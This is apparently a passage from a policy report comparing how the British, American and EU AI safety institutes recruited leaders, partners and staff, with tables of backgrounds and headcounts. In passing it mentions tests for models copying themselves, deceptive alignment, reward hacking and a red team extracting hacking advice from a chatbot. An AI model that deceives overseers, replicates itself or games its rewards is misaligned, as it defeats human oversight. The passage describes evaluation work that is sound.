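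In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with attracting top technical talent despite its lower salaries, but the evidence they link to is the Civil Service Commission's account of its own hiring scheme.

### Partners and advisers

The Taskforce also relied on outside organisations, especially before the Bletchley summit, when it was still too small to build all of its own tests. By 30 October 2023 it had 11 partners:

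| Kind of organisation | Partners |
|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research |
| Cybersecurity and biosecurity firms | Trail of Bits, Gryphon Scientific |
| AI companies | Faculty, Advai |
| Other nonprofits | RAND, Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined |

The AI safety organisations were a minority, but they did much of the work on the risk of people losing control of an AI system. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Apollo Research worked on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Few organisations outside the AI safety community had experience testing for either.

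The institute worked with other kinds of partner on other subjects. Heidy Khlaaf led the cybersecurity work for Trail of Bits. She had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. Their organisation designs ways for the public to have a say in how new technologies develop. RAND, a large American policy research organisation, worked alongside ARC Evals on risks just beyond the current frontier.

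By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partners. Hogarth named three of the new ones, Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, which helped to build evaluations. The institute kept adding partners as its own research team grew.

The advisory board that Hogarth announced in September 2023 had seven initial members, and national security officials were the largest group. Anne Keast-Butler directed GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Matt Collins was the deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, a former venture capital investor, was the chief scientific adviser for national security. The two AI researchers were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian professor who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. Christiano had since co-founded the Alignment Research Center, where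 ARC Evals began, so he had close ties to one of the Taskforce's partners.

Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, joined to speak about AI in public services. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an investor and the chairman of ARIA. His move to Anthropic prompted Onwurah's letter of complaint in September 2026. Three days later, Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he had left the ARIA post.

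Christiano was the only one of the seven advisory board members whose main job was at an AI safety organisation. But an advisory board doesn't choose staff or run tests, so its makeup is weak evidence of the researchers' backgrounds.

### The research leaders

Hogarth first looked to universities for research leaders. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director in September 2023 and kept his associate professorship. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge whose group studied deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the summit.

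Two recruits with different interests followed in October. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where her governance work had included safety protocols for the company's future models. Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit she had co-founded, and had led a machine learning ethics and accountability team at Twitter. She focused on the social harm that existing models cause, which made her the most prominent recruit from outside the circle of people worried about catastrophe.

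Neither Krueger nor Chowdhury stayed long. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months. Hogarth also said that he and Chowdhury had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue her other projects. Little can be concluded from Chowdhury's departure alone, particularly since Krueger, whose work was much closer to the AI safety community's, left at the same time.

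The institute continued to work on her subject. On the same day, Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. As a specialist in the mind, he was better placed than Chowdhury to study how models influence the people who use them, but he had less background in the accountability of companies.

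The best-known researcher to join was Geoffrey Irving. He had co-led a team at Google Brain that used neural networks to prove theorems, then led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is known for "debate", a proposal for supervising very capable AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In July 2023, when Hogarth and Rajkumar were hiring for the Taskforce, a candidate told them they might get good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. Irving left DeepMind that December and started at the institute in April 2024.

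Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) describes what an industry researcher did there. He had expected to give up technical research to advise on policy, because he thought the best safety work needed a lab's access and scale. He later called that view "a bad take", having found more room for independent research than he expected. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. By the end he spent about 80% on advising teams across the institute and the rest on alignment.

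Irving, who had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, also wrote that he had never worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". This suggests that by 2026 most of his colleagues had a broadly similar outlook, wherever they had worked before, though "taking AI seriously" can cover many views about what to fear. The remark is also one senior person's praise for a place he loved, and he probably saw more of the teams working on catastrophic risk than of the rest.

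Irving left in 2026 to move back to the Bay Area for family reasons. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that he had started a nonprofit there with colleagues from the institute's Alignment Team. The organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, has seven named founders. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute, and the other four came from Timaeus, an alignment research group. More researchers from the Alignment Team planned to follow.

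Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which would make it a third to two-thirds the size of the institute's Research Unit. It hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, more than the institute's annual funding of £66 million (about $88 million). The Alignment Team had run the £30 million Alignment Project, which funds outside research on alignment. Some of the team's staff have moved from a public body to the AI safety community, wherever they worked before joining the institute. Irving still advises the institute, which in October was inviting people to express interest in becoming a research director.

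Leung rose further within government than any of the other recruits. The institute made her its chief technology officer in May 2024, seven months after she joined, and in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both jobs in September 2026 because of what the Cabinet Office said were personal circumstances. She became vice-chair instead, and also became security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce.

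In May 2024 the institute listed Gal, Irving, Leung and Summerfield as its research leadership. By October 2026 three of the four no longer worked there full-time. Summerfield was still a research director in June 2026.

Less is public about the team leaders. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads a red team, which attacks a model's safeguards to find out whether criminals could get past them. He joined after studying at Harvard, rather than take a technology job in San Francisco. According to The New York Times, his team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The AI Security Institute's September 2026 advert, *Misuse Red Team*, lists him and Eric Winsor as the team's leaders. Applicants could expect to work with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and possibly with external teams from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards the team tests.

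### The people who ran it

The institute chose directors who knew how government worked. The first, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office. He had earlier led teams working on Brexit and headed COVID strategy at the Cabinet Office in the pandemic's first year. He had no published background in AI. Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", valued Ilott for his ability to build teams and his reputation across Whitehall.

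When the department promoted Ilott in 2025, Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director. Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and had worked in government since 2007. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer interpreted the choice as a sign that the recently renamed institute was committed to national security work and would move closer to the intelligence agencies. Beaumont was a career official, but he also had technical management experience from leading an AI research lab.

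In August 2026 he went back to GCHQ, and the institute appointed two leaders with civilian backgrounds. Henry de Zoete, the new director, had long advised the government on AI, technology and investment, and had helped to set up the institute. He had also founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the American accelerator Y Combinator. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, had spent a decade in government departments, most recently the one that had housed the institute. De Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the institute published at the end of November, introduced both men as the institute's directors.

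Hogarth has been chair since the start. In 2023 he reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, which was unusual access for the head of a body with a few dozen staff. He had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all", he told The New York Times. The sale removed the financial conflict as far as a sale could, but he still knew the company's founders. However, a chair who had never invested in an AI lab might have found it harder to persuade the labs to share their models.

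The division of labour was practical. A researcher from DeepMind knows how to design an evaluation, but usually not how to win an argument with the Treasury or brief a minister before a summit. But the division was never strict. Leung spent a year advising the Prime Minister while running the technical side of the institute. Within days of arriving, Irving was helping to word the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit.

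### Counting the leaders by origin

The institute has not published a breakdown of its staff by previous employer. The table covers 13 leaders and team leads named in public announcements, profiles and adverts. It lists each person under their last main employer and separately notes any earlier AI safety tie. A person has such a tie if, before joining, they had helped to found or worked for an AI safety organisation, or had led safety research at a company or university.

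| Person | Role | Last main employer | Earlier AI safety tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Industry (investor) | None named |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair | Industry (OpenAI) | Co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Industry (Google DeepMind) | Led safety teams at two labs |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University (Oxford) | None named |
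| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University (Oxford) | None named |
| David Krueger | Helped to plan the first research programme | University (Cambridge) | Led an alignment research group |
| Xander Davies | Red team co-lead | University (Harvard, as a student) | None named |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | Other nonprofit (Humane Intelligence) | None named |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Government (Downing Street) | None named |
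| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Government (GCHQ) | None named |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Government (adviser) | None named |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | Government (science and technology department) | None named |
| Eric Winsor | Red team co-lead | Not public in these sources | None named |

Just before joining the institute, four of the 13 worked in government, four at universities, three in industry and one at a nonprofit outside the AI safety community. Three of the four from government were career officials, and the fourth, de Zoete, was an adviser. Winsor's previous employer is unknown.

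Three of the 13 had ties to the AI safety community. All three were among the six people who directed or planned research, and none were among the four who ran the organisation. On this evidence, the community's influence at the top came through people who had reached the institute by way of OpenAI, DeepMind and Cambridge. A count by last employer alone would not have shown this.

The count of three depends on the definition. If only employment at a dedicated AI safety organisation counted, only Leung would qualify. If Hogarth's investment in Anthropic, which presents safety as its purpose, also counted, there would be four. The count also depends on the date, because the 13 were never all in post together. Krueger left in early 2024 and Irving now only advises, so by November 2026 Leung was the only one of the three still in the leadership, though no longer full-time.

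Thirteen people are too few to support a percentage for the whole institute, and they are not a random sample. Announcements favour famous recruits, who are more likely to be professors or to have led teams at well-known labs. They also omit parts of people's histories, especially for younger staff, so the number with ties may be higher than three. The junior researchers, who probably outnumber the leaders by about ten to one, could have a very different mix of backgrounds. The evidence about them is limited and mixed. Three of the five employers that Hogarth named in 2023 were AI safety organisations, while the institute's 2026 adverts emphasised alumni of the frontier labs.

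## Who the US institute hired

The American institute had an advantage that the British one lacked, because scientists at its parent agency, NIST, already worked on AI. Before the institute existed, NIST had written the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to reducing the harm AI systems can do. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, put the scientist who had led that project in charge of the institute's main technical programmes. Of the seven leaders Raimondo named in early 2024, four came straight from federal jobs, two from universities and one from an AI safety nonprofit.

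### The seven founding leaders

NIST (2024) announced the first two appointments on 7 February. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had worked on financial regulation and technology policy at the White House's National Economic Council. Her degrees were in law and social policy, so she knew government better than machine learning, like Ollie Ilott in London, but she knew the policy well. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* quotes President Biden's deputy chief of staff calling her "a driving force" behind the AI executive order that the institute was set up to help carry out.

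The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was a career NIST scientist. She had led the work on the risk framework and was an associate director of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

Raimondo named the other five on 16 April.

| Leader | Role at the institute | Previous post | Source of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Economic policy aide, White House | Government |
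| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Associate director, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Government |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founder, Alignment Research Center | AI safety community |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Director of an AI division, University of Southern California | University |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Deputy chief operating officer, Economic Development Administration | Government |
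| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Professor of political science, Stanford | University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director, National AI Initiative Office, White House | Government |

Christiano, already an adviser to the British Taskforce, was the only leading alignment researcher among the hires. At OpenAI he did pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. He later started a testing project that, by the time of his appointment, had become METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Critics objected to his appointment because of his links to effective altruism.

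His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* credits only him, among the five new leaders, with experience evaluating frontier models. Tabassi's duties also included evaluating large language models, so a NIST scientist and a researcher from the safety community shared responsibility for testing. In Britain, the people who directed research came from universities and companies, and no career official had a technical role comparable to Tabassi's.

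The other appointments met the needs of a new office. Campbell had managed internal operations for 300 people at the Economic Development Administration, another Commerce agency. Reich took public service leave from Stanford to bring in the views of civil society organisations, and could return to his professorship afterwards. Latonero dealt with other countries' institutes and international standards bodies.

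Kelly described her staff as an "interdisciplinary team" in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS. The seven included a lawyer, a computer scientist, a social anthropologist and a political philosopher.

Some of these hires had moved between government and universities in the few years before they joined the institute, so their previous employer alone is a poor guide to their careers. Russell came from a university but had spent more than a decade as a government programme manager at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Latonero came from the White House, but ExecutiveGov's *AI Vet Mark Latonero Joins NIST to Advise on AI Policy* reported that he had been a research professor at Georgetown University before he joined NIST as a policy adviser.

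### Six technical teams

The institute now works in six teams, which NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on 30 September 2026, described as small.

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks on AI agents, such as hijacking, and guidance on defending against them |
| Applied Systems | How AI performs in real workplaces, and whether the tests themselves are sound |
| Chem/Bio | Models' ability to help with chemistry and biology, including the design of molecules |
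| Cyber | Models' ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Frontier Assessment | Overall capabilities of American and foreign models, and tests with labs before release |
| Partnerships | Agreements with labs and universities, guidelines and voluntary standards |

None of the six teams specialises in alignment, though the UK institute has a team dedicated to it. The closest match is Agent Security's work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer intended. Christiano's old title, head of AI safety, also has no obvious equivalent among the teams.

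In December 2025 the institute was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, computational and structural biologists, and people who know how to check that a measurement is valid. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited anyone else with "a passion for AI" to register. The measurement specialists reflect the traditional work of NIST, the institute's parent agency. In AI, that work means checking whether a benchmark tracks the ability it is meant to measure, or how far an automated grader agrees with a human one.

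Each team's job notices suited a different kind of recruit. Frontier Assessment advertised for a "member of technical staff", a title Anthropic uses for its own researchers. Candidates for the lower of its two grades needed a year of specialised experience, which meant understanding machine learning or software engineering, doing AI research or building software, and contributing to technical projects. NIST said that applicants could not use education to qualify, so a start-up engineer without a degree could apply, but a new PhD could not qualify on the doctorate alone.

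NIST advertised the Applied Systems post under the same job classification and at the same two grades, but also asked for a record of authorship on "high-quality, peer-reviewed research", which most successful academics have and few software engineers do. In separate notices, NIST advertised for a social scientist in Partnerships to manage relations with the frontier labs, and for research engineers and scientists in Agent Security.

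The federal system fitted these people into existing job categories. It classes a researcher who measures how well AI agents perform as an "IT specialist", and applicants to Frontier Assessment and Applied Systems had to show competence in customer service. NIST advertised all four posts under its direct-hire authority, which freed it from giving preference to military veterans. Hires for Frontier Assessment and Applied Systems could stay for up to four years without competing again, twice as long as the UK institute's usual 24-month exception.

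NIST could also require the recruit to serve a one-year trial. The job then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own needs as well as the person's performance, so a recruit who took a pay cut to leave a lab could lose the job after a year because the agency's priorities had changed.

#### The people on the teams

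NIST has published little about individual staff. Stevie Bergman heads Applied Systems. The staff page, NIST's *Stevie Bergman* (2019), dates from four years before the institute was founded, which suggests that Bergman had an earlier connection with NIST. Jodi Casabianca is a research scientist on the same team. NIST created her page, *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), in June 2026, so the institute was probably still hiring that summer, between two changes of director.

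Ryan Steed, another scientist on the team, joined in August 2025 after a doctorate in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Steed reports on a personal site that an AI policy fellowship at Princeton provides support. Outside funding like this lets a small institute have more researchers than its own budget would cover.

Jason Liang is a member of technical staff who evaluates models for national security risks. According to his profile on the Institute for Progress website, he studied computer science and mathematics at MIT. Before joining the US institute, he was a technology policy fellow in the House of Representatives and a product manager at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Scale AI has an agreement with the US institute.

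The profile appears because Liang is a technology fellow at IFP, a think tank that campaigns for a larger budget for the institute where he currently works. Nothing indicates that he worked on IFP's cost estimate, but the connection is a reason not to treat IFP as wholly detached.

Three of these four people work in Applied Systems, so they are weak evidence about hiring in Cyber or Chem/Bio, where former staff of intelligence agencies or national laboratories might be more common. None of the four has a publicly stated link to an AI safety organisation, but four people are too few to tell whether that holds for the rest of the staff.

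#### Two offices and borrowed expertise

Staff at the Washington and San Francisco offices work in person, away from NIST's main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised the Applied Systems research post in either city, with the same salary range of $120,579 to $195,200.

Many of NIST's AI specialists work outside the institute. The Information Technology Laboratory, where Tabassi used to work, still runs a separate AI programme that tests systems that generate text, images and video and studies the effects of AI after release. The institute can draw on those career scientists without employing them, so its staff numbers don't reflect much of NIST's AI work.

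Other agencies supply knowledge that the institute lacks. The institute chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, whose other members are the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, 2026). A government biologist who judges whether a model's answer is dangerous may therefore work for another agency.

The March 2026 briefing also listed agreements that gave the institute access to private benchmarks and data. The partners included METR, RAND, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon. METR, a testing organisation that grew out of Christiano's project, was still a source of expertise for the institute two years after his appointment, regardless of how many safety researchers the institute itself employed.

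### How many people work there

NIST has not published a headcount for the US institute comparable to the UK institute's. The best figure is still the outside estimate of 20 to 30 staff that Salvador and colleagues gave in March 2026, which is roughly what the US institute's budget can support.

If the US institute's 20 to 30 people were spread evenly over six teams, each team would have three to five, or fewer after subtracting the director's office. With teams this small, one resignation can halt a project. A cyber team of four that loses its specialist in finding software flaws may have nobody left who can judge whether a model's result in that area is impressive. The UK institute's Research Unit alone has about 120 people, four to six times as many as the entire US institute.

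The March estimate is probably out of date, and may now be too high or too low. Casabianca's page appeared after it, and ABC News reported in November that the institute had "experienced departures". By 30 September none of the six teams was hiring, though Applied Systems was still open to researchers who applied through a National Academies fellowship programme, so academics could apply while engineers from companies had to wait. The programme has deadlines in February and August.

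IFP argues that the shortage of experts already affects the rest of government. It says that briefings to policymakers are infrequent and often "high-level and sanitized", and that many detailed questions, such as whether AI systems already used in classified networks have exploitable flaws, go unanswered because nobody has the resources to work on them. IFP has reason to stress the shortage, but its complaint is consistent with teams of three to five people.

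### Directors after Kelly

Kelly left in February 2025, and it is harder to establish who ran the institute for the next 14 months. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed it and changed its remit that June. Its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, represented it at the March 2026 briefing, and the slides named no director. The post may have been vacant, since chiefs of staff often stand in during a vacancy, but they also give briefings for busy directors.

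| Period | Head of the institute | Last main employer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | White House |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Not clear | |
| April 2026, for a few days | Collin Burns | Anthropic |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | MITRE |
| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Purdue University |

Burns had been a member of technical staff at Anthropic since December 2024. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising where he had worked. The Post reported that officials asked him to resign, while the Associated Press said he was fired.

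His replacement, Chris Fall, had long experience in federal research and no recent job at an AI company. Fall had spent nearly four years as vice president for applied sciences at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked on defence in the White House science office.

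Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that NIST's director had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. But when Fall started, the department's statement praised the leadership he would bring to evaluating frontier models, and the part MeriTalk quoted mentioned no time limit. A planned handover would also usually have a successor ready.

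Arvind Raman took over as acting head only a few weeks after becoming director of NIST on 30 June. He had spent 26 years at Purdue University in Indiana, most recently as dean of engineering, and his research covered atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, says he had worked with NIST scientists on nanotechnology throughout his career. He knows measurement and the agency but has not specialised in AI.

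Raman's double role also removes a layer of supervision. The head of the institute reports to the director of NIST, and Raman has held both posts since July. He must also run the rest of NIST, so the six teams probably depend more than before on their own leads and the institute's other senior officials.

In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that Raman was still acting director. Later that month NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page listed no director.

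### The leaders' backgrounds

This count covers 12 people at the US institute: the seven founders, the three heads since April 2026, Kane and Bergman. As with the UK institute's leaders, each is classified by their last main employer, but the previous employers of Kane and Bergman are not public. Of the other ten, four came from government, three from universities, and one each from industry, an AI safety organisation and another nonprofit. Raman counts as an academic because he had led NIST for only weeks before he became acting head. If he were counted as a government official, the totals would be five from government and two from universities.

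| Last main employer | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 4 | 4 |
| University | 4 | 3 |
| Industry | 3 | 1 |
| AI safety organisation | 0 | 1 |
| Other nonprofit | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |

The American group had more government experience, although the two columns look alike. Counting Russell and Fall, who had worked for federal agencies earlier in their careers, six of the ten Americans with known backgrounds had worked in government before they joined. Kelly was a political aide rather than a career official, and it is unclear from the announcements whether Campbell and Latonero held permanent posts.

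The US and UK totals differ most for hires from industry. Leung and Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, led research at the UK institute for years. Burns, the only American leader to come straight from a lab, lasted only days. Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he founded his nonprofit, so the US institute's leadership had some knowledge of the labs. But a recent job at the wrong lab was enough to end an appointment at the US institute, which engineers considering working there may have noticed.

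By the definition used for the UK leaders, only Christiano clearly had an earlier tie to the AI safety community. Burns may be a second, depending on whether his technical work counts as leading safety research. That makes one or two of ten, compared with three of the 12 British leaders whose background is known, but the difference is too small to mean much. Like the three British leaders with such ties, Christiano ran research or testing, not the organisation.

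The American count should be read with more caution than the British one. Seven of the 12 people were named in two press releases from the institute's first months, and NIST has published no comparable list of leaders since the change of administration. Five of the six team leads are missing from the count. It describes the Biden administration's choices fairly well but the present staff poorly.

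### Reporting to the White House

The institute's careers page, updated in September 2026, calls it a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. Press reports since then describe a second, less formal reporting line to the White House.

| Report | Claim | Source behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, 12 October | The administration plans to move three senior officials to the White House, where they will report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross | A White House official |
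| The Information, 12 October | Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier | A senior Commerce official |
| Associated Press, 8 November | The institute's officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House | Two former government officials |

Reuters repeated The Information's story on the day it appeared but did not confirm it separately, and could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. The evidence therefore comes from two news organisations, and all four sources are anonymous.

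The two accounts overlap but differ in their details. The Information described a future plan, gave the number of people involved, and named two bosses. Kratsios runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross was the National Cyber Director, so the plan involved two White House offices. The Associated Press described a request that had already been made, gave no number, and mentioned one office without naming it. The request may have been the first step of the plan, or a looser arrangement in which staff keep their Commerce jobs and also brief the White House. Neither account establishes that anyone has moved.

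A White House official quoted in The Information said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the White House in. Both agreed that Kratsios and Cairncross helped run the institute, and this is the most credible part of the story because the two sides had reason to blame each other.

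If the Commerce official was right about the date, Lutnick's invitation went out in about April 2026. Fall replaced Burns as director that month, reportedly because the White House wanted Burns out. The White House may therefore have influenced who led the institute before any change in whom its staff reported to.

The three officials would make up 10 to 15% of a staff of 20 to 30, and probably a larger share of those who can speak for the institute to ministers and companies. The acting director also runs NIST, so the people who answer to the White House could in practice have more say over the institute's work than the director does.

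Some of the White House officials involved have since changed. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar. Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). In late November he was also due to take over the White House cyber office, which Cairncross had led, temporarily while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for National Cyber Director, awaits Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If he did, and if the reporting line goes to whoever runs that office, some of the institute's senior staff now report to the director of national intelligence.

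## How other countries staffed their institutes

No other government has built a research team as large as Britain's. The European Commission was hiring for a regulator, so it needed lawyers as well as testers. Japan and South Korea put small units inside public bodies that already employed engineers. Singapore, Canada, France, India and China relied mainly on existing universities and laboratories. Australia, whose institute is the newest, has been recruiting specialists into a government department.

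Most of these institutes belong to the network that leaders agreed in Seoul to set up. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists the network's current members as the US, the UK, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Germany and Italy are no longer listed separately, and India and China are not members. The network has dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes did, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates it.

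### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate for digital policy and grew out of an existing unit there. When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, Kroet (2024) reported that it would employ 140 people and still had to recruit about 80 of them, which implies that about 60 were already in place. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the office, had been an EU official since 1997. Kilian Gross, who took over the regulatory unit, had been developing AI policy in the same directorate, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

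The two positions in that headline, head of the AI Safety unit and lead scientific adviser, most needed technical knowledge, and both stayed empty for a long time. The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to run the safety unit in December 2025, about 18 months after the office opened. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, credits him with two decades of experience in digital policy, so the Commission again chose someone with a policy background.

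The post of lead scientific adviser at the EU AI Office went to an academic, Alessandro Abate. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the think tank Centre for Future Generations had urged the Commission, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, not to fill it from inside. They argued that the adviser would shape later hiring, and that the office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified leader. The Commission advertised the job in late 2024 and had filled it by August 2026. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as a professor of verification and control, a field that tries to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits even when its behaviour is partly random. That is close to the concerns of AI safety researchers, although he came to it through engineering.

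#### Contracts, tests and pay

The European AI Office employs technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrators. Some are permanent officials and others are on loan. In 2024 the European Commission asked member states to lend the new office 20 national experts. Many of the technical staff are contract agents, who work for the Commission for a fixed term.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes the latest round of hiring, which is for about 40 contract agents during 2027. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a total of six years. Candidates must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They register in a central recruitment database and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post becomes vacant, the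 Commission searches the forms for the best matches and may ask those candidates to take a computer-based multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Doing well does not guarantee a job, and the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The call closed on 8 September 2026, and a successful applicant could wait a year or more for a job, in a field where candidates expect to wait about a week. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer, for its article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, that some candidates for the AI Office have taken other jobs while they waited. His organisation campaigns on extreme risks from AI and wants a stronger AI Office, but the timetable in the Commission's call also points to long waits.

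Salaries in the postings Transformer reviewed ran from $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with the British institute's technical scale (roughly $87,000 to $195,000 before tax) but does not close it at the top. Citizenship may be a bigger handicap, since a British researcher at Google DeepMind in London cannot join the AI Office without an EU passport. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, also described an unwritten political preference for hiring staff of varied nationalities. The jobs are in Brussels, which is not one of the European cities where AI researchers tend to gather.

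The Commission has still found some strong technical people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. Three people are too few to represent a unit of about 40, but their backgrounds show that it recruited from universities, companies and another institute.

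#### How many people enforce the law

Published counts of AI Office staff differ mainly in which people they include.

| Date | Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned size of the whole office |
| About the end of 2024 | About 85 | Whole office |
| About the end of 2024 | About 30 | Staff implementing the AI Act |
| May 2025 | About 100 | Whole office |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office |
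| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole office |
| June 2026 | More than 40 | AI Safety unit |
| July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates frontier models |
| August 2026 | 71 | Safety unit and regulation unit together |

The European AI Office took two years to reach the size announced at its launch. Only about half of its staff work in the two units that enforce the AI Act, so its total headcount overstates its capacity for oversight. Other units promote robotics, innovation and the use of AI in health.

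The June figure for the safety unit comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who told the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, Stan (2026) gave the lower figure in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. People may have left in between, or the two counts may treat staff on loan differently.

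Supporters of a bigger EU office have often compared it with the British institute. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote around the end of 2024 that the UK institute had over 150 staff against the 30 or so Europeans working on the AI Act, and concluded that one country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. With about 200 British staff in June 2026 and 71 in the two EU units, the ratio is now just under three to one. It would fall below two to one if the Commission filled all 40 new posts and the UK institute stayed the same size. The comparison is rough because much of the EU's work is legal cases that the British institute has no power to bring.

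Voss wanted more than 200 people implementing the rules. In September 2026, eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) on the Czech site AI Founders.

#### What the staff can do

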